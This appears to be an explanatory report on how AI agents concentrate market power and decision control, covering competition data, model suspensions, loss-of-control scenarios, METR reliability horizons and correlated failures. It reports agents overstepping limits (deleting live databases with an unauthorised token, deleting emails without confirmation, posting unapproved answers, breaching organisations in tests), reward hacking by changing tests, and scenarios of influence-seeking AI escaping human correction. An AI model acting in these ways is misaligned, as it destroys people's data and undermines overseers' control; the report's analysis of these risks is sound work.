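The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by summing the squares of all firms' percentage shares. It runs from near 0 in a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 in a monopoly, and four equal firms would give 2,500. Nvidia's 90% share of graphics processors contributes 8,100. The remaining 10% adds at most 100, if one firm holds all of it, so the index for graphics processors is between 8,100 and 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which here is about 1.2.

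The same calculation isn't possible for models because, as the OECD notes, data on market shares are hard to obtain. The number of developers is a poor substitute, because a market with 47 developers could have an index close to 10,000 if one of them made nearly all the sales.

Companies that sell agent products face a different pressure, because a better model may do by itself what their software used to add. Zhang and Zhang call this the "Wrapper Trap". In their model, general AI capability improves by 10% a year, and a product that overlaps completely with what AI models can do loses 10% of its value each year for that reason alone. With a 20% overlap, the loss is 2%. Products built on private data or specialist knowledge should therefore last longer than a chat window with a few added features. If many of the others disappear, firms will buy more of their agents directly from the model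 providers.

### How strong the competition is

Korinek and Vipra's own work shows the risk of predicting monopoly too confidently. In the first version of their paper, circulated in September 2023 when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, they expected a highly concentrated market for the most advanced models. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggested that anyone with enough money could enter. But OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue.

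The OECD's more recent figures support the same conclusion. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years. This is strong evidence that no single provider controls the market yet.

This evidence is weaker for the market for the most capable agents. A developer counts among the eight if it has the cheapest model at a given level of quality, even one too low for difficult work. The price index also tracks the price per token (a small piece of text), and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If tokens cost a fifth as much but an agent uses ten times as many, the job costs twice as much as before. The OECD itself still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that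 a few sellers dominate it.

Open-weight models are probably the best protection against a few providers controlling the supply. Their developers publish the trained model, so other companies can adapt it and run it on their own machines. In November 2024, the best closed model scored 1340 in the ranking Korinek and Vipra used, and Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 1267. By the ranking's formula, users would have preferred the closed model about 60% of the time. A firm might hardly notice the difference when processing routine invoices, but even a few months' lag could matter a great deal for difficult programming.

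*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, says that open models spare new companies the huge cost of training their own. Running and adapting models may also suit smaller cloud companies without the largest data centres. But CERRE warns that some developers are becoming more dependent on large foundation models. A company that runs its own copy of an open model avoids the developer's outages, but its copy still has the model's flaws.

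A firm can also buy from several providers, for instance by using a cheap open model for routine bookings and an expensive closed one for disputes. This gives it bargaining power and makes it easier to switch providers later. It gives less protection in an outage, because the cheap model may not be able to handle disputes. To be protected, the firm needs two providers that can do the same job, and it needs to keep its instructions and permissions for both up to date.

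### Many brands in one data centre

Suppose twelve companies sell freight-booking agents. They use four different models, with three products on each, and three of the four models run in the same data centre. If that data centre fails, nine of the twelve products stop working. A broker comparing the twelve brands may have no way to find this out, because the sales contract doesn't have to specify where the model runs.

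Close ties between model developers and cloud companies make such overlaps more likely. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by November 2024. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, reports that model developers will have growing reasons to combine with chip suppliers, data suppliers and sellers of consumer products. A company that owns several layers can also favour its own products over its customers'.

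A provider can reduce the danger by running its model in more than one place, but this requires spare machines. If two equal data centres are each 60% full and one fails, the other has to carry 120% of its capacity. While computing power is scarce, a provider earns more by selling spare capacity than by keeping it idle.

Chip supply is even more concentrated than cloud computing, but a disruption to it is less likely to cause a sudden stop. If Nvidia sold nothing for a month, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would later delay expansion and repairs.

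## How control over economic decisions shifts

A company that supplies many agents does not necessarily decide how its customers run their businesses. "Concentration" can refer to four different things, each of which may be held by different people or organisations.

| Meaning | Who might hold it | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Providers | Share of all agent sales or tasks |
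| Income and ownership | Shareholders and founders | Share of profits or wealth |
| Day-to-day decision rights | Managers, employees or agents | Share of decisions that take effect before a person examines them |
| Power to withdraw or change a service | A provider, its own suppliers or a government | Number of customers affected, and the time they need to replace the service |

Market share, ownership, the delegation of decisions to agents, and the power to cut off service can change independently. If 90% of booking agents run on one open-weight model, its developer has an enormous market share but may earn little from it, and can't switch off copies on other people's machines. If a hundred small providers share the market equally but every broker lets its agents sign contracts unread, people have given up most day-to-day decisions even though no provider dominates. A monopoly's ownership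 could be widely spread, with all its shares held by pension funds that have millions of members. A government that owns no shares and sells no agents can still order a provider to cut off its customers, as the United States did in June 2026.

Market share is the easiest of the four to measure. Shifts in decision rights are harder to measure because they happen inside firms, where few people record who actually made a decision.

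### Who fills the gaps in an instruction

Economists studied this problem in contracts between people long before AI. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) observed that no contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. Someone has to decide the cases the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart called the right to do so residual control and argued that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

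An instruction to an agent has the same gaps. Suppose the freight broker's manager tells the booking agent to use the cheapest carrier with a good safety record. That carrier offers to take a load only if the broker accepts responsibility for any damage above $100,000. The instruction doesn't cover this, and an employee would probably have asked the manager. The agent might also ask, or it might refuse the offer, or accept the clause before anyone at the broker has read it.

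The manager keeps the right to overrule the agent but can use it only on cases she knows about. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." In a simplified version of their model, the manager learns enough to judge a case with probability E, and the agent has a workable proposal with probability e. When she hasn't learned enough, she usually does best to accept the agent's proposal. The agent therefore decides a share (1 − E) × e of all cases.

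If the manager can look properly into 30 of the day's 300 loads, E, the share she examines, is 10%. If the agent has a workable proposal for 95% of the rest, it decides 85.5% of all loads. When the business grows to 3,000 loads a day and she still looks into 30, the agent's share rises to about 94%, although nobody has changed its permissions.

The number of decisions an agent makes overstates how much control the manager loses. She can choose to review the 30 largest loads, cap the agent's spending and require it to ask about any unusual clause. She also loses nothing when the agent chooses what she would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole found that delegation also has a benefit, because a subordinate with real authority has more reason to search for good options. That benefit depends on human motivation, so it is a weaker reason for leaving an AI agent unsupervised.

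### The provider's share of control

How the agent responds to the damage clause depends partly on its training. It may accept such clauses if the provider rewarded the model for finishing tasks, or stop and ask if the provider rewarded caution. If 500 brokers use the same model with similar instructions, most of their agents may respond to the clause in the same way. The responses of 500 human booking clerks would probably vary more, because the clerks would have different habits and bosses.

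The provider can also change these defaults later. If an update makes the model ask fewer questions, the brokers' agents start accepting clauses they used to refer to a manager, even though no broker has changed its instructions. The provider's control is limited, because it influences the decision without knowing about the clause and may gain nothing from it. A broker that notices the problem can write a rule for that clause, but the model's defaults will still apply wherever else its instructions have gaps.

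In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared aligning AI with writing contracts between people. They argued that such contracts work despite their gaps because the parties share norms about what is reasonable and courts can supply missing terms. An employee asked to find the cheapest carrier already knows that she shouldn't risk the whole company on one shipment. Today's language models have learned much about these norms from text, which makes them easier to instruct than older software, but a firm has no guarantee that they will apply a norm in an untested case.

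### When a supplier withdraws or changes a service

A government can force a developer to withdraw an AI model with little warning, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to it and to the more restricted Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

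The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and reported that they could do the same task. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent legal process. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after about 18 days, and access returned on 1 July.

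Most customers could switch to another model. The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) describes the notice Anthropic sent to developers. Sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error, and new ones would start on the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. Software that requested Fable 5 by name would stop getting answers until someone switched it to another model. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with the new models.

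*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders publicly asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model. A British minister responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty, or how far a country can rely on technology that another government controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that establish users' nationality.

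Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A firm that had tested its coding agent on the June version would therefore have Opus 4.8 doing part of the work in July.

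There is little sign that customers left because of the suspension. 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian news report, cites data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 American firms. Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11%. The report attributes this to price, saying that firms kept the expensive model for the hardest tasks and gave routine work to cheaper ones. But few firms could have come to depend on a model within three days of its release, and suspending one that had run their bookings for two years would be a much harder test.

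In the other case, customers had far more warning. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several providers. Its contract with OpenAI let OpenAI cancel within a limited period if Cursor changed owners. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed a $60 billion takeover of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. This was 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because other Musk companies had broken them.

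Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, promising more computing power for Anthropic's models in Cursor.

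The 5% figure doesn't show how much some customers stood to lose. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could switch to another model, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or buy access directly from OpenAI and connect it to Cursor. The direct connection would have supported chat and agents run in the editor but not Cursor's background agents or automations, so developers who had delegated the most work would have had the most to rebuild.

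When the deadline for cutting off Cursor arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that existing models stayed available throughout. The cutoff notice still had an effect, because OpenAI had refused to supply future models under the old contract, so its Astra model became available in the tool only under the new one.

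Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. It repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for such capacity. Companies this large can hurt each other, which gives both a reason to settle. A freight broker that spends $10,000 a month has no such leverage, and it could probably change provider in 76 days but not in an evening.

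### Who receives the income

Full automation could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, sets out the pessimistic case. It argues that in the past, machines needed workers to run them, so adding machines made labour scarcer and raised wages. If AI and robots can replace workers entirely, owners can keep adding capital without hiring anyone. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and those who started richest would pull further ahead because they save more and often earn better returns. Trammell and Patel favour taxing capital, which countries would have to coordinate because capital can move abroad.

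The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In a hypothetical economy where the two have equal weight, each starts with half of all income. If capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays unchanged, capital's share of income rises to 91% with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 1%, because workers are now the scarce input that everything else needs. The weak links described by Jones and Tonetti, tasks that only people can do, would keep the economy closer to the second case.

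Workers need not become poorer even if labour's share of output collapses. With an elasticity of 2, output in this example rises about thirtyfold and wages rise 5.5-fold, although workers receive only 9% of output. Wages could fall under other assumptions, for instance if machines could do every job for less than a person needs to live on. A high capital share is also compatible with broad equality if most people own capital through pensions or public funds.

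Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised a more basic objection. He doubts Trammell and Patel's assumption that human owners would keep control of their property in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel ask which people would end up with the money, but his objection also raises the question of whether owning a company would still let anyone decide what it does.

### Three arguments that people could lose control

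In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control over economic decisions. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a measure of success, so it works best for goals that are easy to measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than safety, and profit is easier to measure than a company's value to society. In his scenario, as systems get better at improving these measures, they find ways to do so that don't serve the measures' purpose. People respond with better measures and new rules, which works for a while. Eventually the systems understand the economy far better than the people supervising them, and investors in very profitable companies rely on automated advisers to tell them what their money has achieved.

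Christiano also described a more abrupt outcome. Some trained systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so serves that goal. Society could come to depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, and a war or natural disaster might trigger such a failure.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes a shift in control driven mainly by competition. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it manage staff directly, and eventually use it to replace some chief executives. Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so slower companies lose business unless they automate too. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another in materials, construction, electricity and manufacturing, until this "production web" can run without anyone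 outside it. By the time people agree that it is working against their interests, it supplies so many basic needs that they can't shut it down. Critch stresses that no single system has to seize power. If one company slowed down, another would take its place, so correcting any one company would change little.

Christiano questioned this in a discussion with Critch. He argued that systems that truly served their owners would warn them of the danger and help them agree on a way out. In his view, the scenario could happen only if the individual systems were already failing to do what their owners want. Critch put more weight on the difficulty of getting many owners to act together, even when each is well served by their own systems.

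*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose influence in others, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying the governments that might have restrained them.

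### Whether people keep the power to correct mistakes

These three works each describe a mechanism, but none measures how far the process has gone. Each also needs a further step to get from delegation to a loss that people cannot undo. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three stages: authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They argue that delegation alone doesn't establish the last stage, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

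Owners are the most direct check on a company's decisions because they can dismiss a chief executive or switch off an agent. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia restored 45 jobs within weeks when its voice bot fell short of expectations. Christiano worries that owners will see only what automated systems report to them. This is less of a concern for facts that outsiders can check, such as the money in a bank account or a truck at a warehouse door, than for questions such as whether a product is good for its users.

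Courts can make a company pay for what its software does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. Such rulings give firms a reason to supervise their software. But a court can act only if a victim can identify the harm and a defendant broke a rule, and in Critch's story every company might be acting lawfully.

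Regulators showed in June 2026 that they can stop a leading model within hours, which is evidence that governments still have that power. But the order caused little disruption because the model was new and other models could do most of the same work. A government would hesitate much longer before switching off systems that paid wages or distributed food. The comparison with oil states is also uncertain. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions.

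Competition can lead companies to keep human review or to drop it, depending on who pays for mistakes. Suppose it costs the freight broker $10 to have a person review each load, and the review prevents errors that would cost $14 on average. If the broker would bear all of that cost, a rival that drops the review will be $4 a load worse off. If the broker would bear only $6 and its carriers and customers the other $8, dropping the review saves the broker $4 a load, and the first broker to do so gains an advantage over its competitors. A liability rule that charged the broker the whole $14 would give it a reason to keep the review. Critch's argument is therefore most convincing where the harm falls on people who can't sue, or where nobody can trace it to one company.

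So far, most of the evidence on correction favours the optimists. Firms have rehired staff, and a government has suspended a model and then restored it. But Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit et al. all expect correction to work at first and fail only once dependence is deep, so these early successes don't yet show who is right.

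## Why the behaviour of agents is hard to specify and predict

People can correct an agent only after they notice a mistake, and mistakes are harder to notice when nobody has fully defined what the agent should do. Poorly defined behaviour, which nobody can fully state in advance, differs from random behaviour. A die roll is random but well defined, because anyone can list the six outcomes and their chances. A booking agent might handle 999 out of 1,000 loads exactly as the freight broker wants, and still nobody could list what it might do with the last one.

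Engineers can usually trace faults in conventional software. When a payroll program pays the wrong amount, someone can find the rule responsible, rewrite it and work out which other payments the change affects. An agent has no single faulty line to repair, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, as well as its instructions, its tools and the text it reads during the job. The firm using the agent can add an instruction, or the provider can retrain the model, but either change may alter what the agent does in cases nobody considered. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results.

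### Four sources of uncertainty

Instructions leave things out, as they did with the carrier's damage clause. The broker can add a rule after each surprise, but can't list everything an agent shouldn't do. A written rule also doesn't block the action it forbids. The model receives the rule as text, along with the rest of its input, and can still take the action if its permissions allow it.

Training can reward the wrong thing because, as Christiano pointed out, it works best for goals that are easy to measure. A model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to change the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Similarly, an agent trained to close customer service chats quickly might close them without solving the customers' problems.

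Behaviour also changes with context. The same model with the same instructions may respond differently because of one sentence in a carrier's email or an outdated page in the company's manual. An agent can also lose its instructions during a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the scaffolding often replaces the early part of the record with a summary, which may omit the words "ask me first". Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that, for whatever reason, didn't follow an instruction of this kind. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to recommend which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting them anyway, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

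The provider can also update the model, which leaves the firm using a system it has not tested. An update that improves the average score can still make the model worse at a firm's unusual work. For example, it could halve the broker's booking errors from 4% to 2% overall, yet raise them from 1% to 5% on the tenth of its loads that need refrigeration. The provider would see an improvement even though more of the broker's food shipments would spoil.

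### What a small error rate does to a long job

An agent that nearly always gets each step right can still be unreliable over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% success rate per step would complete a 100-step job correctly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. It would need 99.99% per step to complete the job correctly 99% of the time.

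Checking makes an agent much more likely to finish a long job correctly. If a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent corrects them, the error rate falls from 1% of steps to 0.1%, and the chance of completing a 100-step job correctly rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes agents' progress mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But a check helps only if it can reveal the error. An agent that has misread a delivery date may well misread it again when it reviews its own booking, whereas comparing the booking with the shipper's order in a separate system would expose the mistake.

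Real errors aren't independent. A wrong date at the third step spoils the steps after it, and an agent that misunderstands one customer's order form will probably misunderstand all of that customer's orders. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step. Independent mistakes would spoil about 63 jobs, whereas mistakes in clusters of 20, each cluster all within one job, would spoil only five, though those five would take a lot of work to correct.

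### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

The best measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long an agent can work unattended.

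The table below shows the horizons METR announced for three models in 2025, using its original set of tasks. The last column was calculated for this report. If errors occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
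| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The measured 80% horizons are much shorter than a constant error rate would produce, probably because a model can do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, whatever their length. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, a model would succeed in all six on only one task in 64. A firm that simply repeats a failed job will therefore often get another failure.

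Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate but almost the same one at 80%. An 80% success rate still means one failure in five, so a firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work would need a much higher rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If that continued, an 80% horizon of half an hour would grow to four hours in just over a year.

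METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the newest models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that the tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates for older models also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes.

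The tasks are also easier for agents than most office work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a computer can score. METR found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead. It also times people who know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee might need much less. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth from very different starting points. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model that can do programming tasks that take a person hours might therefore manage only those freight-dispute tasks that take minutes.

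### Agents that deleted data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with the longest time horizons METR had measured.

The agent was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential that didn't match. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it found an access token, which works like a password for software, stored elsewhere in the system. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The command took nine seconds and deleted both the data and its backups, which Railway kept in the same storage volume. Some rental companies then had no record of customers who were arriving to collect cars.

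PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the whole arrangement. His company had created the token for routine work on web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system did not require confirmation before the deletion. The agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) did not prevent it, and Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases.

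When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This explanation, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, from the question and the record it is given.

Better models have not ended these accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and reportedly wiped a finished TV season.

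### Disputed incidents at Amazon and Meta

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them. They said such changes normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it in this case or in an earlier one involving another AI tool.

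Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader access than expected. It called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In its public reply, Amazon said the event was very limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an agent had made this one.

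The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose it. An engineer with the same access would probably have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, a sensible precaution whoever was at fault.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone removed the phrase before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki,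 and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Amazon also denies the Financial Times' claim, repeated by Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that senior engineers would afterwards have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. But Roytburg cites a note in which Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. His acknowledgement is better evidence of a wider problem than the deleted phrase, whose removal might have been an honest correction.

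Meta's incident, also in March 2026, began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer had an in-house agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. By following the advice, the employee exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the exposure lasted two hours, and a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and confirmed what had happened, but insisted that nobody had mishandled user data. Its internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes.

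Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent had needed no privileged access: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Blocking the agent from posting would have prevented this incident, but its advice could have done the same damage if the engineer had read it, believed it and passed it on.

Agents have also gone beyond what they were authorised to do in developers' own tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that same month.

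### Whether people are more predictable

People also delete databases by mistake. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a software company, was trying to repair one database server and ran a deletion command on the wrong one. He noticed within a second or two, but by then nearly all the data was gone. Several backup methods turned out not to be working, and GitLab lost about six hours of its users' data. This is much like what happened to PocketOS, except that a person made the mistake.

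Nobody has a good comparison of error rates. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, and He and colleagues found that developers at one software company did not have to undo a larger share of changes as AI wrote more of the code. Two counts point the other way, but both come from companies with a commercial interest in the risk. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, written by an executive at a risk-management company, cites a study of nearly 178,000 public technology incidents, which found that AI-related incidents made up more than a tenth of reported outages, about six times the 2023 rate. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many jobs agents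 finished without trouble, and AI use has also grown enormously since 2023.

METR's horizons don't settle the question either. METR sets the length of most tasks by averaging the times of the people who succeeded, leaving out those who failed. So if an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, people might also fail some tasks of that length.

GitLab's engineer showed that a person can destroy data as quickly as an agent can, but more happens between human decisions when an agent is doing the work. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. Yue couldn't stop the deletions in time even though she was watching her inbox.

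To guard against unpredictable behaviour by employees, firms divide duties, cap what one person can spend and require a second signature. They can apply the same controls to agents, and at both PocketOS and AWS a control of this kind was missing. Accountability is harder to transfer. An employee who deletes a database has to answer for it and will probably be more careful next time, whereas an agent has no job to lose and may repeat the mistake unless somebody changes its instructions, its permissions or the model. However, a correction that works can reach every copy of an agent at once, which staff training cannot do. The deploying firm usually remains responsible to its customers, as Air Canada did, but responsibility inside the firm is less clear. Under Amazon's explanation, for example, an engineer is answerable for a deletion that Kiro chose.

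The comparison with people is weakest at scale. Suppose 20 clerks at the freight broker each book 15 loads a day and get 2% of them wrong, all in different ways. The broker has about six bad bookings a day, and its employees are used to sorting them out. An agent that works perfectly for 99 days and then gets all 300 loads wrong on the hundredth averages three bad bookings a day, half as many as the clerks. But the broker has to deal with 300 angry customers at once, and other brokers that use the same model may have the same failure that day.

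## Why systems built on the same model fail together

Suppose each of ten freight brokers has a 1% chance on any given day that its booking agent fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten agents fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. If the failures all have a single cause, such as a faulty update to a model that all ten agents use, the probability is 1%, and all ten fail together on about three to four days a year.

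Brokers average one failure every ten days whether or not the failures share a cause, but when they do, the brokers all fail at once and no other broker is left to take the loads.

The brokers' systems can fail together without being identical. Even if only a tenth of each broker's risk comes from a shared cause, all ten fail together about one day in a thousand, which is 10¹⁷ times as often as they would if their failures were independent. It is therefore important to know how much of the risk different systems share.

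### Worse decisions without a breakdown

A monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when competing firms all adopt the same more accurate algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that one vendor offers to both firms. Both methods make mistakes. The two human evaluators make theirs independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

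In an invented example, two firms hire from the same three candidates, who are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
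| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

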